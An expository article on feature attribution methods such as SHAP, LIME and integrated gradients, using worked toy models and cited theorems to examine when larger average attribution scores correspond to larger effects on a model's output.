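# Do Larger Feature Attributions Mean Larger Effects on a Model's Output?

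## What attribution scores measure and how they are averaged

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction by a machine learning model, such as a patient's estimated risk of death. It gives each feature, or piece of information the model received, a number for how much it contributed to that prediction. Researchers often compute these numbers for thousands of predictions, average their absolute values for each feature, and use the averages to rank the features by importance. In doing so, they assume that features with larger numbers have larger effects on the model's output.

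A medical example shows where such a ranking comes from. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) used the records of 14,407 people examined in a US health survey in the early 1970s. Each record held 79 measurements, including age, sex and systolic blood pressure, and 4,785 of the people were recorded as having died before 1992. The team trained a model made of several thousand small decision trees to predict each person's risk of death, then computed a SHAP value, one of the most widely used kinds of attribution, for every person and every measurement. In one of the paper's bar charts, the length of each bar is the average size of a measurement's SHAP values.

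A feature with a longer attribution bar does not necessarily have a larger effect on the model's output, because the bar's length is not calculated by changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the bar for blood pressure is twice as long as the bar for some blood test. Changing the blood pressure reading might not change the output twice as much as changing the blood test result, and it might even change it less.

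### Features, attributions and baselines

An attribution is the score a method gives a feature for one prediction. A feature is anything that can be scored this way, such as a column in a table, a pixel, a word, or an internal part of a network like a neuron. Local explanation methods explain one prediction at a time, while global analysis draws conclusions about a model's behaviour over a whole set of inputs.

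Many attributions also need a baseline, a reference input (or set of inputs) to compare against. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue for a baseline because people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The baseline represents the cause's absence. The paper suggests a black image for pictures and a vector of zeros for text.

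### How five methods compute a score

Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$, $x_i$ for the value of feature $i$, and $x'$ for the baseline. The simplest attribution is the gradient,

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the slope of the output as feature $i$ moves slightly away from its current value. Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the value itself, $x_i \cdot \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$.

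Both scores can miss a feature that plainly mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues give a model with one input that rises in step with the input until it reaches 1 and stays flat afterwards. Going from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 moves the output from 0 to 1, yet the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient is zero too. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight path from the baseline to the input:

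$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 along half of the path and 0 along the other half, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions of all the features sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

The choice of baseline can determine how inputs rank, even for the same model and prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give each input a score of one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second input differs from the baseline.

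SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players. For a subset $S$ of the $d$ features, let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the others take values from the data. The SHAP value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \not\ni i}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

Each term is the change in average output when feature $i$ joins a group of known features, and the formula averages these changes over all the groups it could join. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which fills in missing values based on the known ones, so a tall person's unknown weight would be a plausible weight for somebody tall. They also allowed features to be treated as independent to simplify the calculation. In *How to safely discard features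 based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) note that most practitioners use a version that ignores the dependence between features. When features are correlated, the two versions can give different scores.

LIME takes yet another route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model $g$ to the behaviour of $f$ near one input:

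$$\arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $L$ measures how poorly $g$ approximates $f$, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to inputs close to $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. To explain a decision about a document, LIME deletes words at random, runs the classifier on each altered copy, and fits a linear model that uses only a few words. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can be important near one input and unimportant overall, or the reverse.

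### One linear model, two rankings

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a linear model simple enough to check by hand. It predicts an investor's capital in ten years from the amounts placed in two investments, here called A and B:

$$C = 1.05\,A + 10\,B.$$

The investor has put 100,000 dollars into A and 1,000 into B, so the model predicts 115,000. SHAP also needs a data set for comparison. Ancona and colleagues do not supply one, so we assume the average investor puts 98,000 dollars into A and 500 into B.

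| Method | Score for A | Score for B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.05 | 10 | B |
| Gradient times input | 105,000 | 10,000 | A |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 105,000 | 10,000 | A |
| SHAP, compared with the average investor | 2,100 | 5,000 | B |

The gradient measures sensitivity. An extra dollar in B brings in almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in A, which matters to someone with money still to invest. Gradient times input measures contribution. Most of the predicted 115,000 dollars comes from A because so much money is already invested there. (The paper prints B's contribution as 1,000 dollars, but it must be 10,000 to match the paper's total.) Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and gradient times input a global attribution, although both concern a single input.

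In a linear model, a feature adds the same amount whichever features are already known, so averaging over groups doesn't change that amount. A feature's SHAP score is therefore its coefficient times its distance from the mean, $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$. This investor's holding in A is close to average and the holding in B is double the average, so B again has the larger score. The two scores sum to 7,100 dollars, the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee give the same formula, but they print the model's intercept where the average prediction should be.

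### Averaging over many inputs

To get from single predictions to a ranking for the whole model, researchers usually compute the mean absolute attribution. Over $n$ inputs it is

$$\bar\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\big|.$$

The SHAP software documentation page *bar plot* defines a feature's global importance as this average. The chart shows at most ten bars by default.

The signs are dropped because a signed average would give every feature a score of zero. In the investment model, investors above the mean get positive SHAP values and investors below it get negative ones, and these cancel exactly over the whole data set. With the signs dropped, the average for a linear model is the size of the coefficient times the typical distance from the mean. If that distance is 16,000 dollars for A and 400 for B, the averages are 16,800 and 4,000. A therefore ranks first for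 the model as a whole, even though B ranks first for the investor in the table.

The average loses the direction of an effect and combines its size with how common it is. A measurement that shifts the output by 10 units for one person in a hundred, and does nothing for the rest, has a mean absolute attribution of 0.1, the same as a measurement that shifts the output by 0.1 for everybody. In the mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues found many medical tests with small averages and very large SHAP values for a few people. The average also hides interactions, such as a blood pressure of 180 raising the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. Lundberg and colleagues recommend plotting a dot for every person next to the bar chart, which shows much of what the bars leave out.

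There are other averaging rules, and the choice among them can matter a good deal. LIME's overall score for a word is the square root of the summed sizes of its attributions over all documents, so a common word such as "the" can score highly just because it is frequent. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) compared this rule with two others. One averages only over the documents where a word occurs, and the other starts from LIME's score and lowers it for words whose attributions are spread over many classes. They deleted words from documents in the order of each ranking and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On a sentiment classifier and a classifier of newsgroup posts, deleting words in the order given by LIME's rule lowered the probability only slightly more than deleting them at random,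 and no more than that for the first few deletions. Both alternatives lowered it clearly more. All three rankings started from the same LIME attributions, so the difference came from the averaging.

### The magnitude assumption

The claim behind the bar chart can now take an exact form. Let $\Delta_i(x)$ be the effect of feature $i$ at input $x$, meaning the change in the model's output when somebody changes that feature in a stated way. For a single input, the magnitude assumption is

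$$|\phi_i(x)| > |\phi_j(x)| \;\Rightarrow\; |\Delta_i(x)| > |\Delta_j(x)|,$$

and for averaged scores it is

$$\bar\phi_i > \bar\phi_j \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}\,|\Delta_i(X)| > \mathbb{E}\,|\Delta_j(X)|.$$

Few users need every pair of features to be ranked correctly. A high rank correlation is often enough. Rank correlation measures how closely the two orderings agree, from -1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

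Even if the feature with the larger attribution has the larger effect at every input, the feature with the larger average attribution may not have the larger average effect. For example, at one input feature P has attribution 3 and effect 2, while feature Q has attribution 1 and effect 1. At another input, P has attribution 1 and effect 1, while Q has attribution 2 and effect 5. The attributions order the effects correctly both times, but P has the larger average attribution (2 against 1.5) and Q has the larger average effect (3 against 1.5). Ordering the effects correctly at each input does not guarantee that a score of 2 corresponds to the same size of effect at every input.

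Van der Linden and colleagues find it reasonable to assume that a larger LIME attribution means a larger effect when comparing features of the same input. They are less certain that this holds across inputs, because the size of an attribution also depends on how many features the explanation includes and on the prediction that LIME is approximating.

### Which effect?

The definition does not specify how to change the feature. "Effect" can mean at least five different things, and in the investment model they lead to different results.

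- A small nudge. Add one dollar to a holding and see how far the output moves. B has the larger effect, 10 dollars against 1.05.
- Removal of one feature. Set one holding to zero and leave the other alone. A has the larger effect, 105,000 dollars against 10,000. In image and text models researchers call this ablation or occlusion.
- Replacement by a typical value. Swap one holding for the average investor's. B has the larger effect for this investor, 5,000 dollars against 2,100.
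- Share of output variance. Ask how much of the variation in predictions across investors comes from each holding. If the holdings vary independently, with standard deviations of 20,000 dollars for A and 500 for B, then A accounts for about 95% of the variance.
- Loss of accuracy after retraining. Delete a column from the data, train a new model without it, and compare the two models' errors. The formula for $C$ cannot settle this one. If another column carries nearly the same information, the new model may lose almost nothing.

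Retraining differs from the other approaches because it compares two models and needs the true outcomes. A feature can have a large effect on one model's output even if retraining without it causes no loss of accuracy. Scores can also reflect accuracy without retraining. Sarpong and Commey describe SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to a model's average error and so gives a global score directly.

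In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) worked out which effect several attribution methods should predict on single inputs. They multiply the attribution scores by a change in the input to predict the change in the output, then look for the scores with the smallest average squared error. When the change is an ever smaller nudge to one feature, the best scores are the gradient. When one feature is set to zero, the best prediction is the change in output that removing it produces. Shapley values are best when random groups of features are removed and very small and very large groups get more weight.

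This result gives the magnitude assumption some support, but only when the attribution method matches the effect being measured. Even then, the best forecast may be poor. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they compared can predict the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot represent interactions between features.

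Larger attributions also cannot mean larger effects for every method at once. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. When two methods rank two features in opposite orders, at most one of them can match the order of the features' effects under any given measure of effect.

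### Effects on the model and effects in the world

All five effects concern a model. Entering a lower blood pressure into the mortality model changes its prediction, but that change does not show whether a drug that lowers blood pressure would lengthen the patient's life.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME showed that one prediction relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The attribution was informative about the model, which did respond to the word, but not about belief, since adding "Posting" to a message does not change what its author believes.

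Sarpong and Commey call the confusion of these two kinds of effect a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings. Applied researchers make the same mistake when they read SHAP rankings as lists of causes. An attribution supports a causal conclusion about the world only with further assumptions about how the data were generated, and according to the survey, studies rarely state those assumptions.

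### What people do with the rankings

Researchers most often use these scores to rank features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues collected examples from several sciences. One team predicted people's physiological age from routine medical tests and used mean absolute SHAP values to pick the top 20 of 48 variables. Another studied wastewater treatment and chose 4 of 32 features for a closer look. Selecting features this way requires the top of the ranking to be right, but mistakes near the bottom do little harm.

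Discarding the features with the lowest average scores assumes that a small average score means a small effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that this assumption can fail. They built a model with two features whose data points all lie on a ring. One feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring, so its average is zero, yet the output changes with it. This is possible because SHAP mixes feature values from different data points and so runs the model on combinations off the ring, where the researchers were free to choose outputs that bring the score to zero. A model trained in the ordinary way may never behave like this, but the example rules out a general guarantee. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also observe that scientists often mention discarding features by this method but are careful about actually doing it. Sarpong and Commey caution that even a correct Shapley score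 may be poorly suited to selecting features, because dividing credit among features is a different problem from choosing the best subset of them.

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks rely on the assumption that larger attributions mean larger effects to decide where to look. A language model has too many components to examine each one closely, so they score the components using methods that take little compute, such as attribution patching (a gradient-based estimate of what replacing a component's activation would do), and investigate those with the highest scores. They may therefore miss a component that has a large effect but a low score.

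## Small models in which the ranking holds or reverses

In a model with two or three features, you can compute every attribution and effect exactly by hand, so any disagreement between them cannot be due to estimation error. The four models below are a linear model, one with a rare feature, one with features that matter only in combination, and one with features that can substitute for each other.

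The SHAP formula is easiest to apply by hand in the form that Lundberg and colleagues describe: reveal the input's features one at a time, note how far each one moves the average output, and average its movements over every possible order. Two features have only two orders, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big].$$

All the features below are independent, so the two versions of SHAP give the same values, as Sarpong and Commey note.

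### A linear model

The final grade of a university student is a linear model that Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, uses as an example. Suppose course A counts for 75% of the grade and course B for 25%:

$$f = 0.75\,A + 0.25\,B.$$

In A, half the students score 68 and half score 72, so the average mark is 70. In B, half score 48 and half score 72, so the average mark is 60. The average grade is 67.5.

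As in the investment model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient $w_i$ times its distance from the mean, so its mean absolute SHAP value is

$$\bar\phi_i = |w_i|\;\mathbb{E}\big|X_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i]\big|.$$

A student with 72 in A and 48 in B has SHAP values of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 for A and 0.25 × (−12) = −3 for B. They sum to −1.5, the difference between this student's grade of 66 and the average grade. Every student is 2 marks from the average in A and 12 marks from the average in B, so the mean absolute SHAP values are 1.5 and 3, and B ranks first.

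Several measures of effect give the same ranking. Replacing a student's mark with the course average changes the grade by exactly 1.5 for A and 3 for B. Replacing it with a randomly chosen student's mark changes the grade by an average of 1.5 for A and 3 for B. B accounts for 80% of the variance in grades. The magnitude assumption therefore holds exactly in a linear model when inputs are replaced by their average, both for single inputs and for averages over inputs.

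The ranking reverses for other effects. One extra mark raises the grade by 0.75 in A but only 0.25 in B. Setting a mark to zero lowers the grade by an average of 52.5 points for A and 15 for B. Course B explains most of the differences between students because its marks vary more, but a student with time to earn one more mark would gain more by earning it in A.

Främling reserves the word "importance" for the weights and calls SHAP values "influence", because a course's influence on a grade is defined only relative to a reference group. On this view, mean absolute SHAP is a doubtful measure of importance. The paper proposes contextual importance instead, which is the range of outputs that one feature can produce while the others stay fixed, divided by the range that all the features can produce together. If marks run from 0 to 100, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.25. When the limits aren't set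 in advance, Främling suggests taking them from the training data. Over the observed marks, A can change the grade by 3 points and B by 6, out of a total of 9, so B ranks first again. The rankings therefore disagree mostly because they assume different ranges for the features, and this disagreement would arise without SHAP.

The effect of a one-unit change also depends on the choice of unit. If the university marked B out of 10 instead of 100, B's coefficient would become 2.5, and an extra mark in B would have a larger effect than an extra mark in A. The SHAP values would stay the same. Comparing effects per unit is fair only when the features have comparable units.

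Researchers can report both a feature's mean absolute SHAP value and its effect per unit. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that score the answers of language models, lists the mean absolute SHAP value next to the slope of a line relating a feature's values to its SHAP values. In a linear model, that slope is the feature's coefficient, which is its effect per unit. The slope is unreliable for curved relationships. For example, if $f = x^2$ and $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal odds, the SHAP values are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. Their mean absolute value is 0.44, but the slope is zero. *φ-Table* (2025) allows for this by using mean absolute SHAP only to select features. It then fits a separate simple model to the outputs to find the direction and size of each selected feature's effect.

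Mean absolute SHAP and variance gave the same ranking of the two courses. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that the two measures always rank features the same way when the features of a linear model follow normal distributions. Every feature's average distance from its mean is then $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times its standard deviation, so mean absolute SHAP is proportional to $|w_i|\sigma_i$. The result applies to a classifier's log-odds, but the paper gives no such formula for its probabilities. The ratio of average distance to standard deviation is different for other distributions, and it can be very small for a rare feature.

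### A rare feature with a large effect

Let $R$ and $C$ be features that are either 0 or 1, and let

$$f = 10R + C.$$

$R$ is 1 in 1% of inputs and $C$ is 1 in half of them. The linear formula gives $R$ a SHAP value of 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 when $R$ is 1 and 10 × (−0.01) = −0.1 when $R$ is 0, so the mean absolute SHAP value of $R$ is 0.01 × 9.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.198. The SHAP values for $C$ are 0.5 and −0.5, so their mean absolute value is 0.5.

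| Quantity | R | C | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.198 | 0.5 | C |
| Average effect of swapping in a random input's value | 0.198 | 0.5 | C |
| Average effect of setting the feature to 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | C |
| Effect of flipping the feature | 10 | 1 | R |
| Contribution to output variance | 0.99 | 0.25 | R |

The first two rows match exactly, as they must for two-valued features in a linear model. If a feature is on with probability $p$, two randomly chosen inputs differ in it with probability $2p(1-p)$, and swapping one value for the other then changes the output by $|w|$. The average effect is $2|w|p(1-p)$, which is also the mean absolute SHAP value. Each bar in the standard bar chart for such a model therefore equals the average effect of a random swap.

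The mismatch with variance comes entirely from how the SHAP values are averaged. Each SHAP value is exactly the change from replacing that feature with its mean, but variance is an average of squares, and squaring gives the 9.9s far more weight. *CIMLA* (2023), a method for finding how causal networks differ, squares the SHAP values, averages them and takes the square root. For this model, that gives 0.995 for $R$ and 0.5 for $C$, which reverses the usual ranking. The two rules disagree when $R$ is on for between about 0.25% and 2.6% of inputs. Below that range both rank $C$ first, and above it both rank $R$ first.

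Averaging ranks still places the rare feature $R$ below $C$. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* also ranks the features within each input and takes the harmonic mean of each feature's ranks, which gives extra weight to first places. Here $R$ comes first in only 1% of inputs, so its harmonic mean rank is 1.98, compared with 1.005 for $C$.

Even in single predictions, the scores don't match the effects of flipping features. In the 99% of inputs where $R$ is off, its score is −0.1 and the score of $C$ is 0.5 or −0.5, yet turning $R$ on would change the output by 10. SHAP compares a feature's current value with its average, which for a rare feature is close to "off", so the score can be small even when turning the feature on would change the output a lot.

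The row that matters depends on the use. A hospital can read the usual bar chart to learn which test contributes most to its typical predictions, but to learn which test could reveal a patient in danger, it also needs the largest attributions. In the mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues found that rare, large effects always raised the predicted risk. They suggest this is because an out-of-range measurement can point to many ways of dying early but few ways of living unusually long.

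### Features that matter only together

The next model has three features, each +1 or −1 with even odds:

$$f = x_1x_2 + 0.6\,x_3.$$

The average output is zero. Revealing $x_1$ first leaves it at zero, because $x_2$ is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. Revealing $x_1$ after $x_2$ moves the average output by $x_1x_2$. Each order is equally likely, and the position of $x_3$ makes no difference, so

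$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12 x_1x_2,\qquad \phi_3 = 0.6\,x_3.$$

The SHAP values have sizes 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 at every input, so these are also the average sizes, and $x_3$ ranks first. But flipping $x_1$ or $x_2$ changes the output by 2, while flipping $x_3$ changes it by only 1.2. Setting $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$ to zero changes the output by 1, 1 or 0.6, respectively. The gradient has these same sizes, so it also ranks $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$. SHAP reverses the order in every prediction, so averaging doesn't cause the reversal.

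In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) prove the general rule behind this result. They write the model as a sum of main effects, which each depend on one feature, and interactions, which each depend on several. A feature's SHAP value is its main effect plus half of every two-way interaction it belongs to, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. If $f$ contained the product of ten such features, each would get a score of 0.1, although flipping any one of them would still change the output by 2.

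The Shapley formula can also divide variance among features. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) compares the resulting Shapley effect with the main effect, which is the variance a feature explains alone, and the total effect, which also includes all its interactions. The Shapley effect lies between the two. In this model, the product contributes a variance of 1 and $x_3$ contributes 0.36, so the formula assigns more variance to the interacting pair.

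| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Main effect on variance | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Shapley effect on variance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Total effect on variance | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |

Mean absolute SHAP and the Shapley effect both split the interaction equally, but they rank the features differently. SHAP gives each feature half of the interaction's output, which accounts for a quarter of its variance, while the Shapley effect gives each feature half of the variance. Earlier, squaring the SHAP values before averaging put the rare feature first, but it does not change the ranking here because each feature's values all have the same size.

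SHAP interaction values separate the interactions from the main effects, using a table for each prediction with main effects on the diagonal and interactions elsewhere. In this model the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ has a total size of 1, larger than the 0.6 for $x_3$. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) used such values on a mortality model. Once the interactions were subtracted, people with the same blood pressure had nearly the same SHAP value for it. Lundberg and colleagues used interaction values to find that the difference in predicted risk between men and women was largest at age 60, while the ordinary scores showed only that being male raised the risk. They estimated that, without a method designed for trees, computing interaction values for their kidney disease data would have taken over three years of processor time, compared with almost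 two days for ordinary SHAP values.

Interactions can also cancel main effects. Suppose $f = x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, where each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1 + x_1x_2$, which is zero when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, but setting $x_1$ to zero there changes the output from −2 to −1. Hiabu and colleagues show the same cancellation with correlated features. Over all inputs, the mean absolute SHAP value of $x_1$ is 1. Hiabu and colleagues suggest adding the absolute values of the main effect and interaction parts instead, which gives 2. This prevents cancellation but still splits each interaction between its features, so the three features in the earlier model still score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. They also suggest scoring each interaction separately, which puts $x_1x_2$ ahead of $x_3$ in that model.

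A feature can even get a large score for a prediction that did not use it. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes a model with a switch that chooses between two formulas. In a smaller version, the output is $x_1$ when the switch is off and $4x_3$ when it is on. The switch is equally likely to be on or off, and $x_1$ and $x_3$ are again +1 or −1.

When the switch is off, changing $x_3$ has no effect on the output. But in half of the orders, SHAP reveals $x_3$ before the switch, when the model might still use it, and the average output changes by $2x_3$. In the other half, it doesn't change. The SHAP value of $x_3$ is the average of the two, $x_3$, which has size 1. The same calculation gives $x_1$ a size of 0.75, so the unused $x_3$ ranks above $x_1$, the feature that produced the output.

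Averaging over all inputs corrects this mistake. The mean absolute SHAP values are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_3$, and flipping them changes the output by 1 and 4 on average. Amoukou and Brunel argue that a sound explanation of one prediction should assign nothing to an irrelevant feature. That objection applies to reading single explanations, and much less to comparing only the averages of $x_1$ and $x_3$. Averaging still ranks the switch too low. Its average score is 1, half that of $x_3$, although flipping either one changes the output by 4 on average.

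### Features that can replace each other

Let

$$f=\min(x_1+x_2,\,1),$$

with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). One feature is enough to bring the output to its maximum. SHAP now fills in unrevealed features from the baseline, so $v(\varnothing)=0$ and $v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=v(\{1,2\})=1$. Whichever feature comes first moves the output by 1, and the second adds nothing:

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.5.$$

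Integrated gradients also assign 0.5 to each feature. The gradient at the input is zero, as in the one-input model of Sundararajan and colleagues. Setting either feature alone to 0 does not change the output, but setting both to 0 lowers it by 1, the sum of the two SHAP values.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network that computes this function to argue against both gradients and single removals. They say that removing inputs one at a time may understate their importance. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. It also gives 0.5 to each feature here.

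Whether a SHAP value of 0.5 is too high depends on which features someone plans to remove. With a third feature, the ranking by SHAP value can reverse the ranking by removal effect. For $f=\min(x_1+x_2,1)+0.3x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), the SHAP values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, but the effects of single removals are 0, 0 and 0.3. A researcher who can drop only one feature should not choose $x_3$, even though it has the lowest SHAP value. Dropping $x_1$ doesn't change the output, but it raises the SHAP value of $x_2$ to 1, so the researcher should recompute the scores before dropping another feature.

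A score of 0.5, which came with no effect in the other model, can also come with the largest possible effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when two features are both 1. At (1, 1), against a zero baseline, each feature again gets a SHAP value of 0.5, because only the second feature revealed changes the output and each is second in half the orderings. Removing either one lowers the output by 1.

Averaging over inputs can give the right ranking or the wrong one, depending on how often the features are on. Suppose all three features are on independently with probability $q$, and the baseline stays at zero. The mean absolute SHAP value of $x_1$ is $q(1-q)+q^2/2$, and that of $x_3$ is $0.3q$, so $x_1$ always ranks above $x_3$. The average effects of removing them are $q(1-q)$ and $0.3q$. When each feature is on in half of the inputs, these effects are 0.25 and 0.15, and the SHAP ranking is right.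 When each is on in 90% of the inputs, the effects are 0.09 and 0.27, and the ranking is wrong. The order of the effects reverses once $q$ passes 0.7, because $x_2$ is then usually on, and removing $x_1$ has no effect when $x_2$ is on.

Ancona and colleagues saw a similar conflict in a classifier of handwritten digits. They deleted pixels from an image in ranked order, once using the ranking from single-pixel removal and once using the ranking from integrated gradients. The single-pixel ranking lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking had lowered it more. They suggest that several white pixels had little effect individually but a large effect together. Saturation is also a problem inside language models, where researchers use gradients to estimate the effects of components.

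### Which score tracks which effect

The table shows which effects each score ranks correctly and which it reverses. "Swap" means replacing a feature's value with its value from a random input.

| Model | Score | Ranks correctly | Reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean absolute SHAP | Replacement by the average, swap, variance | One extra unit, setting to zero |
| Linear | Gradient | One extra unit, setting to zero | Replacement by the average, swap, variance |
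| Rare feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Swap, setting to zero | Flip, variance |
| Rare feature | Root-mean-square SHAP | Flip, variance | Swap, setting to zero |
| Interaction | Mean absolute SHAP | Main effect on variance | Flip, setting to zero, Shapley effect, total effect |
| Interaction | Gradient size | Flip, setting to zero, Shapley effect, total effect | Main effect on variance |
| Saturation, at (1, 1, 1) | SHAP | Removing x₁ and x₂ together, against removing x₃ | Removing one feature |
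| Saturation, at (1, 1, 1) | Gradient | Removing one feature | Removing x₁ and x₂ together, against removing x₃ |

The mismatch between the rare feature's rank and its variance is the only SHAP reversal that comes purely from averaging, and a different average corrects it. The other reversals are already present in the scores for single inputs. In the linear and interaction models, each feature's score has the same size at every input, so any way of averaging those sizes gives the same ranking. Correcting the ranking in these models requires a different score, such as a slope that gives the effect of a one-unit change or a separate score for each interaction.

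## Theorems on what attribution scores can establish

In the small models, ranking features by attribution can reverse the order of their effects, but these examples don't show how general the problem is. Several theorems cover whole classes of models. Some show that one cannot infer a feature's effect near an input from its SHAP value. Others guarantee that a feature with a low enough average score can be removed with little change in the model's output.

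### Models with the same score can behave differently

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) shows what one can learn about a model's behaviour near an input from the attributions at that input, for every method that is complete and linear. Completeness, as before, means that the attributions sum to the output minus its average over the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

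Together, the two properties fix the score in any model of the form $f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

The score compares the function's value at the input with its average over the baseline. The slope at the input doesn't appear. Take a model with two features, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 in the baseline:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + h(x_2),\qquad h(t) = -8\max\big(|t|-\tfrac12,\,0\big).$$

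The function $h$ is flat at zero in the middle and falls steeply on both sides, so its average is −1. At the input (0, 0), $x_1$ has a score of 0 and $x_2$ has a score of 1, but moving $x_1$ by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1, while moving $x_2$ by 0.1 changes nothing. The magnitude assumption therefore fails for small changes at this input. It holds for averages over all inputs, where $x_2$ has both the larger mean absolute score (1.125 versus 0.5) and the larger mean absolute slope (4 versus 1).

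Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any attribution score is compatible with any local behaviour. Given an input, a feature, a score, and a way for the output to respond when the feature moves by up to some distance $\delta$, there is a model that responds in exactly that way and receives exactly that score from every complete and linear method. Such a model can be built from a function of the chosen feature alone that behaves as required within $\delta$ of the input. Bending the function up or down further away can bring its average over the baseline to the value that gives the chosen score, without changing its behaviour near the input.

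The proof requires two conditions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood, which a black image or a training set nearly always does. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that match the chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, can represent any such function if the chosen behaviour is also piecewise linear. Linear models fail the second condition because their slope near one input fixes their slope everywhere.

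### No better than a coin

The theorem takes the form of a statistical test. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output stays flat when a feature moves by up to $\delta$, or rises with it. The user sees only the attributions and then either accepts or rejects flatness. The specificity of the user's rule is the probability of accepting flatness when the model is flat, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting flatness when the output rises. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. For any complete and linear method and any rule,

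$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the model and rejects flatness at random with probability $p$ has a specificity of $1-p$ and a sensitivity of $p$, which already reaches this limit. Using the attributions is therefore not guaranteed to be better than random guessing.

The bending argument lets us construct a flat model and a rising model with identical attributions. Because the rule uses only the attributions, it rejects flatness with the same probability $p$ for both models. Its specificity is therefore at most $1-p$ and its sensitivity at most $p$. The same argument applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as rising and falling, a distinction that matters to a loan applicant deciding whether to raise or lower a figure on the form.

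Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study by Liu and colleagues of the eligibility rules for cancer trials. Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment changes patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the scores without further knowledge of the model, though it doesn't prove the conclusion wrong.

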